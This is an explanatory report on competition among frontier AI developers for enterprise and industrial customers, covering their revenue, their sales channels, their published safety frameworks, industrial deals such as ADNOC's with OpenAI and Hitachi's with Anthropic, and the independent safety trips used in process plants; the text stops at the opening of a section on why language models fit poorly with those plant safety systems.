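# Competition among AI developers for industrial and enterprise customers, and its effect on safety commitments

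## Who is competing for large companies, and what have they promised on safety?

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available. The three that matter most to large organisations are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, which makes Gemini. Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI also train frontier models, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba release models that anyone can download and run.

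Much of these companies' revenue now comes from enterprise deployment, although the public knows them mainly for their chatbots. Enterprise deployment is the use of a model in an organisation's work, under contract with the developer or a reseller. Organisations are increasingly buying agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps by using software tools, with limited human direction. An agent might reconcile a month of invoices or rewrite an old program. The buyers include oil companies, manufacturers and utilities, which run operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and production lines. Some of them also run critical infrastructure, meaning systems, such as power, water and transport, whose failure would endanger public safety or essential services.

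The same developers have publicly promised to test their most capable models and to hold back those they cannot make safe enough. Keeping such a promise can delay a sale and let a rival win the contract, so commercial competition can affect safety commitments.

### Why organisations matter more than subscribers

Individuals pay a developer a fixed monthly fee or nothing, while organisations mostly pay by use. Use is measured in tokens, which *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (Hindustan Times) describes as the small units of text, code or images that a model reads and writes. An agent that works through a company's entire code base overnight uses far more tokens than a person who asks questions for an hour, so the bill grows with the amount of work the customer hands over.

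An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* put the enterprise share of Anthropic's revenue at roughly 80%. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports the company's own customer counts, taken from the document it filed before selling shares to the public. More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the twelve months to September 2026, up from a little over 950 a year earlier. About 250 customers each brought in at least $10 million, and replacing one of them would take some 42,000 people paying $20 a month for a year. The five largest customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so a few purchasing decisions can affect the company's results.

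OpenAI started with consumers. ChatGPT has about 100 million paying users, but they are only 8.5% of its weekly users, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Hale, in *OpenAI snaps up consulting company to help spread the word about AI*, noted that enterprises supplied 40% of OpenAI's revenue in May 2026. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, reports that business customers' share passed half of revenue in the third quarter, ahead of OpenAI's year-end projection.

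These counts combine all kinds of organisations, from refineries to advertising agencies, so they don't show how much of the demand comes from heavy industry. Anthropic names manufacturing among the industries it is targeting, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit*, but this isn't yet evidence of income from manufacturers.

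### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

Anthropic's figures are better documented than OpenAI's. They come from its prospectus and from a November amendment, which Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* summarises. US securities rules require an independent auditor to examine the annual accounts in such a filing but allow unaudited figures for the quarters since. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has judged its accuracy. OpenAI has made no such filing. Its third-quarter revenue became public through The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, which relied on a person familiar with the matter. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, Bloomberg also had an unnamed source, and OpenAI declined to comment.

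Companies and reporters also quote a run rate, which extrapolates sales from a recent short period to a full year. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) gives OpenAI's latest run rate but doesn't name a source.

| Company and period | Revenue | Operating result | Standing of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, full year 2025 | $4.59 billion | loss of $8.06 billion | Company filing; annual accounts, which an auditor must examine |
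| Anthropic, July–September 2026 | $16.96 billion | loss of $567 million | Company-stated in a filing; the rules require no audit of a quarter |
| OpenAI, July–September 2026 | about $10 billion | loss of $10.9 billion | Unnamed sources, on figures OpenAI gave investors |
| OpenAI, end of November 2026 | run rate of about $50 billion a year | not reported | Press report with no named source |

Run rates are the least reliable of these figures. OpenAI's rate of $50 billion a year means about $4.2 billion a month, but its third quarter averaged $3.3 billion a month. Either September was far better than July or the two figures measure different things. An earlier figure for OpenAI was near $70 billion, and Blake attributes part of the drop to a change in accounting. The simplest way to compare the two companies is to multiply third-quarter revenue by four, which gives about $68 billion a year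 for Anthropic and about $40 billion for OpenAI.

Even that comparison needs a correction, because the companies record sales through cloud providers differently. Suppose a manufacturer pays Amazon $100 to use Claude and Amazon keeps $16. Anthropic records $100 of revenue and $16 of marketing cost. *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) points out that OpenAI records only its own share on some sales of this kind. OpenAI has told investors that Anthropic's method inflates revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic answers that accounting standards call for this method because it is the principal in the sale. 龙 relays both positions from Reuters in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, along with the estimate of 16 cents on the dollar for 2025.

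Anthropic remains ahead of OpenAI after the correction. In the first half of 2026, its fees to channel partners, a group that includes the cloud providers, rose by $2.7 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. That is about a sixth of its revenue for the period. Subtracting a sixth from its third-quarter figure leaves about $14 billion, well above OpenAI's $10 billion.

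The lead is not settled, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had reason to feel pressed at the end of 2026. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from more than 140% to about 47%, level with OpenAI's. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company returned to an operating loss after a profitable second quarter. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's run rate was flat through October and November, and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections.

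### How a model reaches a large company

The simplest way for a developer to sell to a large company is a direct contract. The company buys accounts for its staff or connects its own software to the developer's servers, and the developer bills it. A spokesperson for OpenAI told TechTarget that OpenAI had sold more than 6 million seats of ChatGPT Enterprise (*OpenAI Frontier AI agent platform targets enterprises*).

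Many large companies already rent computing from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and they can buy Claude through those accounts. The cloud provider bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. These sales made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and 48% in the first half of 2026. The arrangement saves customers from adding a new supplier but is awkward for Anthropic, which in its filing calls the cloud providers "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors" and warns that they can see its prices and might favour their own models. OpenAI has moved the same way by renegotiating its contract with Microsoft in spring 2026. Verdict's *OpenAI launches DeployCo for enterprise AI deployment* reports that the new terms let it work with Amazon and Google too.

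Companies with access to a model still have to work out how to use it, and consulting firms help them do this. In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Frontier, a platform on which an organisation can build, deploy, supervise and govern agents that work across its customer records, personnel systems and internal support tools. Customers could not simply install it at launch. OpenAI's engineers fitted it to the systems of HP, Intuit, Oracle, State Farm, Thermo Fisher and Uber, the six initial customers. In its launch post, OpenAI credited an AI agent with $1 billion of additional revenue at a large energy producer. It did not name the producer, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

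Later that month OpenAI announced its "Frontier Alliances" with four consultancies. According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI partners with McKinsey, BCG, Accenture, and Capgemini*, McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group advise a client's leaders on where to use agents and how to reorganise work around them, while Accenture and Capgemini handle data architecture, cloud infrastructure and integration with the client's existing software. All four are building teams with OpenAI certification. IBM has since added an OpenAI practice to its consulting arm and will train thousands of consultants and engineers for it. ITPro's *OpenAI forges closer ties with IBM in enterprise push* lists financial services, government and telecommunications as the first targets, but not heavy industry.

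The most intensive route to large customers is through forward-deployed engineers, who work for the developer inside a customer's organisation and build systems on the developer's models. In May 2026 OpenAI set up a majority-owned business for this work, the OpenAI Deployment Company, with more than $4 billion from investors and consultancies led by the private-equity firm TPG. It agreed at the same time to buy Tomoro, a consultancy with about 150 engineers. In July, *OpenAI buys Northslope to sell AI adoption, not models* (Dina, 2026) reported a second purchase. A typical project begins with an assessment of which workflows would gain most, according to Techzine's *OpenAI launches Deployment Company to build and deploy AI systems*. The engineers then build and test systems that connect OpenAI's models to the customer's data, tools and processes.

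One to five engineers join a customer's team for months or years, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised by 赵 in *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”*. In an example from the same account, staff at the Spanish bank BBVA had worked for months on a tool for analysing credit risk. An OpenAI engineer proposed a different design, in which one set of agents checks the output of others, and accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%. BBVA is also a founding partner of the Deployment Company, so its praise comes from an interested party.

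Anthropic announced a similar services firm within hours of OpenAI's venture becoming public. Its founding partners are Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs. According to DIGITIMES Asia's *OpenAI, Anthropic race to lock in enterprise AI deals*, the firm is valued at about $1.5 billion, with $300 million coming from each core partner. OpenAI's venture is valued at about $10 billion. Both ventures' investors bring customers as well as money. OpenAI's partners have ties to more than 2,000 companies, and a private-equity owner can steer the businesses it controls towards a supplier it partly owns.

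Fast access to new products is part of what these channels offer. The Deployment Company's clients get the latest models as soon as they become available, according to Techzine, and OpenAI's consulting partners get early access to its tools, according to Axios' *OpenAI-Anthropic enterprise rivalry heats up*. A developer that has sold early access has one more reason to avoid delays, but these reports don't show that a developer has ever made a release decision on that basis.

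### What makes customers stay or leave

Large companies often use more than one AI supplier. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, surveyed senior executives at 100 of the world's 2,000 largest companies and found that 81% used three or more model families in testing or production. Less than a year earlier, the share was 68%. The sample was not random, and only 11% of the companies were manufacturers. All three writers work for a16z, a venture-capital firm, and disclose that it invests in OpenAI. Their description of OpenAI as the clear enterprise leader is therefore somewhat suspect. The finding on multiple suppliers is less so, because it doesn't favour OpenAI.

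In January, 78% of the surveyed companies had OpenAI's models in production and 44% had Anthropic's. By spring, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in enterprise revenue after its coding tool caught on, according to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones*. Executives told Axios that their IT teams avoid long commitments to any one model so that they can switch when another takes the lead.

Many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and could cut or cancel their spending at any time, according to Muppidi and Hirsch's *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (2026). The research firm Forrester, in *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, advises buyers to keep that flexibility. In Axios's *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), one chief executive called the risk of enterprises switching to cheaper models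 "existential", and Anthropic warns in its own filing that customers may move to lower-cost or open-source alternatives. OpenAI cut prices during 2026 and in October released GPT-6.1 Terra, a model for high-volume work such as invoice processing, at half the price of two others in its range.

Customers stay with a developer mostly because of the work they have already done to use its models. An agent in daily use has permissions, connections to company databases and instructions tuned to one model, and the customer has to test all of these again before switching to another. Wang and colleagues report that switching costs are rising and that many OpenAI customers still run older models because those work well enough. They also found that 65% of respondents preferred to buy products from their existing suppliers when those suppliers offered them. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about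 900% in September 2026, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending, in total, about nine times as much.

Together, these surveys suggest that a developer rarely loses a system that already works but can easily lose the next project to a rival. If so, competition should be strongest around the release of new models, when customers decide which developer to use for their next agent. This inference is drawn from buyers in general. A factory or a utility might well switch more slowly than a bank, but the surveys include too few factories and utilities to tell.

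### What the developers have promised

A safety commitment is a developer's public promise to test, protect, restrict or delay its models, or to disclose information about them. The most important commitments are in the developer's safety framework, its published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards.

A framework starts from a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a duty begins. A common example is the ability to give an untrained person real help in making a biological weapon. The framework requires a safeguard at each threshold, such as stronger protection against theft of the model, filters on its answers, or restricted access, which means releasing the model or some of its capabilities only to vetted users. Somebody must judge whether a model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguard is good enough. In OpenAI's first framework, an internal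 safety group advised, the company's leadership decided, and the board could reverse the decision. The last part of a framework is disclosure, mainly through the system card, a document the developer publishes with a model to report its capabilities, tests and safeguards. A developer can go further and admit an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company with continuing access to its models and staff.

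A framework can be weak in any of these places. A vague threshold lets a developer decide late that it applies, and without disclosure nobody outside the company can tell. Some frameworks also contain a competitor clause, which lets the developer's obligations depend on what rivals do.

Anthropic published the first of these safety policies, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December, and Google DeepMind issued its own framework in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the South Korean and British governments, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI (now SpaceXAI). They agreed to publish frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and to define the thresholds at which risks would become intolerable.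 They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments are voluntary, and developers have since rewritten their frameworks.

Promises outside a framework tend to be looser. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The statement directly addresses commercial rivalry, but it would be hard to show that Anthropic had broken it, because it sets no threshold beyond the company's own confidence and names no safeguard that an outsider could look for.

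Amodei's promise and the Seoul commitments both concern whether and when a developer releases a model. Promises about what customers may do with the model afterwards usually take the form of a usage policy, which the customer accepts in the contract and the developer enforces by watching for breaches and cutting off offenders. For example, a water company might buy a model through a cloud provider and have a consultancy connect it to the software that schedules the pumps. If the model met every condition for release, the developer has kept its promise about release, but whether the model may change the schedule without a person's approval depends on the contract, the consultancy's design and the water company's own rules. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM, which resell or install models, signed the Seoul commitments, but the consultancies McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group, Accenture and Capgemini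 did not.

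## What have AI developers agreed to do in heavy industry?

In 2026, OpenAI signed an agreement with a state oil company, and Anthropic signed agreements with an industrial conglomerate and with suppliers of software that factories and utilities use. In most of these agreements the model gives advice or handles paperwork, and the cases where it operates a machine by itself come from laboratories. This evidence covers only industrial customers. It records what companies agreed to do, so it can't show whether the prospect of a sale changed a developer's safety decisions.

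For safety, the size of a deal matters less than how close the model gets to the machinery. Take a pump with a worn bearing. A model could be involved in five ways, each leaving people with less control than the one before:

1. It reads documents, and finds the page of the manual that deals with bearings.
2. It recommends, and advises an engineer to replace the bearing within a week.
3. It changes business records after approval, ordering the part and booking a technician once a planner agrees.
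4. It changes equipment settings after approval, slowing the pump once an operator agrees.
5. It controls equipment unaided, and slows the pump without asking anyone.

A mistaken order wastes money but can usually be cancelled, whereas a mistaken pump speed can wreck the pump or injure the person beside it before anyone has read the log.

### ADNOC's oilfields

ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, signed a multi-year agreement with OpenAI and the Abu Dhabi technology group G42 on 2 November 2026. ADNOC says it will be the first energy company to use Frontier, OpenAI's agent platform. According to *ADNOC signs deal with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026), the companies have not disclosed the agreement's value or when the system will start work.

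ADNOC will begin with plans for developing oil and gas fields, which cover matters such as where to drill, what to build on the surface and whether the investment will be profitable. Its specialists now study the rock, the facilities and the economics one after another. Gulf News reports that OpenAI's models will process all three together, using decades of data from thousands of wells, several stacked reservoirs and hundreds of surface facilities, along with capital costs and commercial factors. ADNOC expects to prepare complex plans in hours rather than months.

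That is a forecast made at a signing, and the coverage of the deal mentions no trial plan. Even if the forecast is right, a faster plan isn't necessarily better. Months of successive studies also give each department time to catch another's mistakes. If a plan takes only an afternoon, ADNOC will have to do that checking afterwards, which will reduce the time saved.

In the other initial use, agents will estimate the value of oil still in the ground. They will continuously forecast crude supply, demand, prices and margins, and estimate how each decision would affect production, refining, logistics, sales and trading. For example, if they forecast weak prices for one grade of crude, it might be better to pump from a different reservoir.

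ADNOC says its experts will "retain oversight of consequential decisions", according to The Tribune's *ADNOC signs landmark partnership with OpenAI and G42*. Stanciuc writes of "major decisions" and Entrepreneur Middle East's *ADNOC Makes AI History With OpenAI and G42 Partnership* of "critical decisions", so the press seems to have had no definition to work from. It is also unclear whether oversight means approving a decision beforehand or reviewing it afterwards. This probably matters little for a field plan, since a company is unlikely to spend billions of dollars on drilling without senior approval. The valuation agents are a harder case because they could shape hundreds of small choices a week, none of which looks consequential alone.

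Some of the impressive figures in the coverage come from ADNOC's older systems and don't measure what agents on OpenAI's platform can do. More than 40,000 employees have ChatGPT Enterprise, and ADNOC puts adoption above 97%, but these figures only measure chatbot use. A separate model called ENERGYai handles reservoir analysis. ADNOC developed it with the company AIQ and trained it on more than 50 years of company data. The reported 30–40% cut in engineering effort comes from a centre that monitors more than 120 drilling rigs.

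G42 supplies the computing in the United Arab Emirates for ADNOC's agents and is also building OpenAI's Stargate data centre there. ADNOC's agreement was one of four that Abu Dhabi organisations made with OpenAI that day, so a dispute over a safeguard at ADNOC would affect OpenAI's much larger relationship with Abu Dhabi. Running the agents on G42's machines may also make it harder for OpenAI to enforce its usage policy. It is unclear from the published accounts how much of the agents' activity OpenAI will be able to see.

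### Hitachi's infrastructure business

Hitachi supplies equipment and software for energy, rail and industry. Its partnership with Anthropic, announced in May 2026, covers energy, transport, manufacturing and finance. Hitachi plans to deploy AI, including Claude, across all business processes for its entire workforce of roughly 290,000 employees, and to train about 100,000 of them as AI specialists. The 290,000 figure is the scope of the plan, not a count of Claude users.

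Hitachi will build Claude into HMAX, the range of AI products for infrastructure that it offers customers. Customers' on-site staff would manage equipment by asking questions in ordinary language, and the software would plan maintenance to reduce cost and downtime. Anthropic's engineers and Hitachi's experts in office systems, operational technology and cybersecurity will develop these uses in a joint team of about 100 people, which Hitachi expects to grow to 300.

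Most of this is advice, but two items could go further. Hitachi's list of internal uses includes "automating maintenance and operational processes in hardware environments", but Hitachi doesn't say which processes or whether a person approves each action. Hitachi also wants Claude to help write and analyse code for its customers' critical systems, and this work is hard to place on the five-step scale. Suppose Claude writes part of a program that operates the circuit breakers in a substation. An engineer reviews the code and installs it, and the program then operates the breakers for years with no model involved, so the review has to catch any errors before installation.

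Hitachi acknowledges the danger, writing that once AI is embedded in real infrastructure, "exceptional levels of safety, reliability, and trust are essential." It asserts that Claude meets these requirements, but cites no test, certificate or operating record. Hitachi also plans to act as "Customer Zero", using the tools in its own operations and passing on what it learns. This is more reassuring, because customers may be spared faults that appear first in Hitachi's factories. But Hitachi doesn't promise to wait for such results before selling. It describes a continuous flow of lessons into products for customers, so it could easily test the tools and sell them at the same time.

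### The software that factories already run

Manufacturers usually track their orders, stock, suppliers and production schedules in enterprise resource planning (ERP) software. Infor, SAP, Oracle and IFS all sell it, and Claude works or will soon work with products from each of them.

On 12 November 2026, Anthropic launched Claude for Manufacturing, an add-on for its assistant. It supports connectors to Autodesk Fusion, Infor, Microsoft 365 and Oracle NetSuite, and contains 17 skills, which are instructions for particular tasks. According to *Anthropic launches 'Claude for Manufacturing'* (Kinney, 2026), the tasks include quoting for a new job, investigating a failed inspection, diagnosing a breakdown, finding another supplier and reporting on production.

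Thomas reports in *Anthropic Debuts Claude for Manufacturing* that Anthropic says it built the add-on so that the person responsible can review and approve work before it reaches a customer or supplier. That guards against sending out a wrong quote, but it doesn't obviously cover work that stays inside the company, such as a diagnosis that sends a mechanic to the wrong valve. Anthropic also promises only that a manager can review the work, and a busy manager might approve a hundred drafts without reading them.

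Claude can edit designs as well as read them through the Autodesk connection. Autodesk's *Integrated CAD, CAM, CAE, PCB and PDM* describes outside AI systems that access design data and perform actions within Fusion, which engineers use to design parts and prepare them for manufacture. A wrong dimension would reach a machine tool only after somebody released the design, but the machine would then cut the part to that dimension.

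Infor announced its own partnership with Anthropic on the same day, presenting it as a way to turn "insights into actions" (Infor, 2026). Authorised users in manufacturing can query Infor's data and start approved ERP actions through Claude, according to *Infor and Anthropic Move Claude Into Governed ERP Transactions* (2026), published by the research publisher Frontier (not OpenAI's platform of the same name). "Approved" could mean that a company approves certain types of action in advance, after which any authorised user can trigger them by asking Claude, or that someone approves each change as it comes up. Under the first arrangement, Claude could misread a request and alter a purchase order before a second person saw it.

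SAP's plans go about as far and would reach more companies. SAP (2026) announced in May that Claude would power agents that look up data, make updates and trigger approvals step by step for hundreds of thousands of customers. The agents could, for example, reroute a supplier's order in mid-shipment. SAP and Anthropic will also build custom agents for industries including utilities. SAP says these agents will operate within the processes its customers have defined, so a utility that requires two signatures on a purchase would presumably keep that rule.

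IFS applies Claude more directly to machinery with Resolve, a maintenance system. Anthropic's *IFS Nexus Black builds industrial AI with Claude* explains that Resolve analyses thousands of images of equipment and correlates them with sensor readings, so that engineers can fix problems before equipment breaks. The evidence of benefit is thin. Value The Markets' *IFS Partners with Anthropic to Enhance Industrial AI Solutions* reports a projected saving of £8.4 million a year, once the system is in routine use, at the Scottish distiller William Grant & Sons, where 38% of repairs used to be urgent. The same investor-news item mentions restoring power up to 40% faster after storms, but this is IFS's design goal for Resolve, not a measured result.

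Forrester's *What Anthropic’s Two Recent Announcements Mean For Manufacturers* describes Resolve and Anthropic's new services firm as together marking a move from office software into operational technology. This is right about the data, since Resolve reads sensors on working machines. But in the uses described so far, Resolve warns technicians or sends them to a site, and the technicians do the repairs.

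### A common language for machines

On 27 August 2026, Anthropic released the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a specification that lets agents operate physical devices, as a research preview for laboratories and advanced manufacturers. *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI* (Forlini, 2026) describes MHS as the company's first venture into AI that works directly with physical objects.

Machines from different makers usually have different programming interfaces, and specialists can spend weeks or months connecting them. Under MHS, every device gets a driver, software that translates between the device and a computer. All drivers accept the same simple commands, such as "read" to fetch a temperature or "write" to set one. Anthropic says this reduces the work to hours or minutes.

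The driver also stores information that isn't in the machine's code, such as the weight of a robot arm, which the user types in or provides by answering an agent's questions. The driver uses this information to produce a reference file listing what the device can measure, what an agent may adjust and which safety limits apply. In an example from The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude*, a vendor could use the file to cap the speed and angles at which a model moves a heavy arm.

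An agent can then send commands one at a time, checking the result after each, or write a program that sends them automatically. Claude did both with a laser in Anthropic's tests. It made an adjustment, checked on a camera where the beam had moved, and repeated this until it had learned how the laser behaved. Then it wrote a script that aligns the laser with a single command, without further reasoning by Claude.

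Anthropic published the early results, which come from its partners. QuEra, which builds quantum computers, had an agent develop a controller for lasers that must hold a very precise frequency. The controller restores that frequency 99.3% of the time without human help, although Anthropic doesn't give the number of attempts. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University ran a type of drug-dose experiment about three times faster than before.

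When foam in protein samples caused errors at Genentech, a biotechnology company, researchers had to guide Claude to see that the fault was physical and not a software bug. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's physical reasoning still needs expert oversight. This kind of confusion wastes a few samples in a laboratory, but a model that mistook a real leak for a faulty sensor in a plant might leave a pump running.

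ABI Research expects concerns about "deterministic outcomes" to limit the use of MHS in automation. A deterministic system does the same thing whenever it receives the same input. Production lines depend on this consistency, which language models don't guarantee. Scripts like the one for the laser partly address the concern, because a fixed program runs the same way each time. But it also repeats any mistake it contains, so someone has to test it before using it on a production line.

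MHS works with any developer's model, and Anthropic plans to make it open source. Jonah Cool, who leads Anthropic's scientific partnerships, told Forlini that the company doesn't want scientists to be locked in to one vendor. This openness could also increase competition, because switching is easier if a rival's model can use the same drivers. A less careful developer's model could use them too, and the plant would then rely on the driver's limits and its own staff rather than on Anthropic's safeguards.

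Anthropic let its partners connect equipment before it had finished the safety work, but only in a preview that users must apply to join. It is still developing what it calls a physical safety roadmap, and it will use the preview to build more safety evaluations. That work may coincide with the EU's Machinery Regulation, which covers AI-based safety functions from 20 January 2027. The Next Web points out that a file limiting a robot arm's speed might count as such a function.

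### Siemens, Nvidia and other established suppliers

OpenAI and Anthropic are entering a market where industrial suppliers already have customers, equipment and data. Siemens sells much of the software and control equipment that factories use, and it is building what it calls an industrial AI operating system with Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips. Much of the work described in Siemens' *Bringing AI to the physical world* relies on digital twins, detailed simulations of a product or plant that let engineers try a change before making it in the factory.

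The two companies have been testing applications in live production at Siemens' electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany. The applications help the factory start making new products faster and adjust its production plans, and a related project prepares the inspection of circuit boards. The partners are also working towards digital twins that optimise operations "without human intervention", which would be the top of the five-step scale. Siemens says joint projects have produced measurable results, but its overview of the partnership gives no figures.

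Siemens names no frontier developer as a supplier for this work, and its chip-design tools use Nemotron, a family of models that Nvidia trains itself. But Siemens still has ties to other large AI developers. *Software stacks, data flows, and production logic are being reorganize* (2026), an overview from the industrial trade fair Hannover Messe, reports that Siemens expanded a partnership in March 2026 with Alibaba Cloud, part of a group that trains its own large models.

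Siemens' chief executive, Roland Busch, has complained that many general-purpose models were trained on hardly any industrial data. He has an interest in saying so, because Siemens can offer such data, but the ADNOC deal fits his point. Decades of well records aren't on the public internet, so a developer that wants its model to use them has to make a deal with the company that holds them. This ought to give large industrial customers some bargaining power, perhaps over safety terms as well as price.

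Honeywell, another established supplier, already sells an AI assistant for the control rooms of process plants. In pilots with the oil companies Chevron and TotalEnergies, it predicted alarms 5 to 10 minutes ahead on average. Unlike ADNOC's forecast, this result comes from working sites, though Hannover Messe gives no rate of false alarms. Forrester asks who decides "when humans no longer have time". That question arises in control rooms, where an operator with five minutes to spare may simply follow the recommendation on the screen, despite having the formal right to refuse it.

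The American shipbuilder Huntington Ingalls Industries agreed in April 2026 to bring AI-guided machines from GrayMatter Robotics into surface preparation, coating and inspection. The company cites a 14% rise in throughput for 2025, but that came before the agreement.

### Where each arrangement stands

The table gives the furthest step the companies have publicly described for each arrangement. The working system may do less, and a customer's private contract may allow more.

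| Arrangement | Furthest step described | Who approves | What stands behind the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADNOC, OpenAI and G42 | Recommends | ADNOC's experts, for "consequential" decisions | Forecast only |
| Hitachi and Anthropic | Recommends; some automation of maintenance planned | No rule given | Plans only |
| Claude for Manufacturing | Drafts documents; can change designs through Autodesk | The person responsible, before work goes to a customer or supplier | Anthropic's description of a released product |
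| Infor and Anthropic | Changes business records | Authorised users, for approved actions | The companies' description |
| SAP and Anthropic | Changes business records | The customer's existing processes | Plans only |
| IFS Resolve | Recommends | Maintenance staff carry out the work | Projected savings |
| Model Hardware Standard | Controls equipment unaided, in laboratories | Experts supervise; the driver sets limits | Partners' results, published by Anthropic |
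| Honeywell's control-room assistant | Recommends | Plant operators | Pilot results at two oil companies |
| Siemens and Nvidia | Plans production; autonomous operation is a goal | No rule given | Tests in live production |

The two largest customers, ADNOC and Hitachi, are low on the scale, while the deepest access to equipment is in small laboratory projects. The reason may be caution or incompatible equipment. Many older machines have no programming interface, and MHS can't connect to them until their makers add one. If that is the obstacle, industrial customers could move up the scale quickly once compatible equipment is on sale.

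No arrangement in the table clearly stops at the fourth step, where a model proposes a change to a machine and a person approves it, though one might expect a plant to pass through this stage first. MHS could support it, since an agent can read from a device freely and wait for permission before writing to it. But the early projects Anthropic describes mostly aim to remove people from routine steps.

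### How the announcements present safety

OpenAI's safety language in the ADNOC deal is general. According to The Tribune, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of "a shared commitment to safety, accessibility and responsible innovation". The only statement about control, that experts keep oversight of consequential decisions, describes what ADNOC's staff will do and places no duty on OpenAI.

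Anthropic's partners use its reputation for safety as a selling point. Hitachi's release calls Anthropic "a global leader in AI safety research and trusted AI models". In SAP's announcement, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, promised "the trust and governance SAP customers rely on", which credits SAP's controls as much as Claude. Anthropic's page on MHS is more specific, describing limits built into the driver and a mistake Claude made. It is written for engineers who will connect real devices and need to know what can go wrong, whereas Hitachi's release is for investors and potential clients.

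Neither Hitachi's release nor the coverage of the ADNOC deal specifies who can shut the system down, who must report an accident, or whether the developer has to warn the customer if later tests find a dangerous weakness in the model. The contracts may well cover all of this, because an oil company has good reason to insist on such terms and little reason to publish them. The developers' general usage policies also apply. But a safety term in a private contract isn't a public commitment, and if a developer relaxed such a term to win a customer, people outside the two companies would probably never find out.

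## What protects a plant or a power grid when a general-purpose model is brought in?

Engineers who design a chemical plant assume that its control software and operators will sometimes make mistakes, so they install separate equipment that stops the process before a mistake causes an accident. That equipment protects people whether or not a language model is reliable, as long as the model can't alter it. Human approval, official guidance, law and contracts add protection, most of it weaker. The evidence below concerns industrial sites, apart from one experiment with sales assistants, and none of it measures the effect of competition between developers.

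### How a plant shuts itself down

The International Electrotechnical Commission, whose standard IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems across industry, gives the example of a vessel that bursts if the pressure inside rises too far (IEC, 2022). The ordinary control system keeps the pressure within its normal range. If the pressure reaches 2.6 bar anyway, a second system, made up of a sensor, a controller and a valve, has to open the valve within two seconds. Engineers call this automatic intervention a trip.

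A trip is useful only if it still works when the control system has failed. HSE, Britain's workplace-safety regulator, therefore wants the two systems to be sufficiently independent. A shared sensor, power supply or maintenance routine could disable both at once, so engineers physically separate the systems and often use different technology for each. HSE also prefers simple devices to complex ones.

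The size of the danger determines how reliable a trip has to be. Suppose a process would kill one person every 10 years without protection. A safety function that cuts the risk by a factor of 80 reduces this to one death in 800 years. IEC 61508 sorts such factors into four safety integrity levels (SILs). PR electronics, an instrument maker, lists the failure rates that go with them:

| Level | Risk reduction | Permitted failures, if needed at most once a year | Permitted dangerous failures, if needed more often or continuously |
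|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10 to 100 times | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 demands | one per 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| SIL 2 | 100 to 1,000 times | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 demands | one per 1 million to 10 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 demands | one per 10 million to 100 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 demands | one per 100 million to 1 billion hours |

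The factor of 80 falls within SIL 1. The valve on the pressure vessel has to cut the risk by a factor of 150, which puts it in SIL 2.

Good components aren't enough to reach a safety integrity level. HSE studied 34 incidents involving control systems and traced 44% of the failures to mistakes in specifying what the system should do. Another 15% came from design and 6% from installation, so most of the faults existed before the equipment entered service. IEC 61508 therefore sets requirements for every stage of a system's life, from the first concept to later modifications, and for the competence of the people involved.

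A further 20% of the failures came from changes made after the system had gone into operation. This is why plants practise change control. An engineer who wants to raise the trip point from 2.6 to 2.8 bar has to describe the change, reassess the hazard, test the result and have the approval recorded.

### Why language models don't fit this system

Developers test a language model mostly by giving it large sets of tasks and counting its successes, and by hiring people to attack it. The results describe its average performance on those tasks, while a plant engineer needs to know how often it will fail dangerously in one job.

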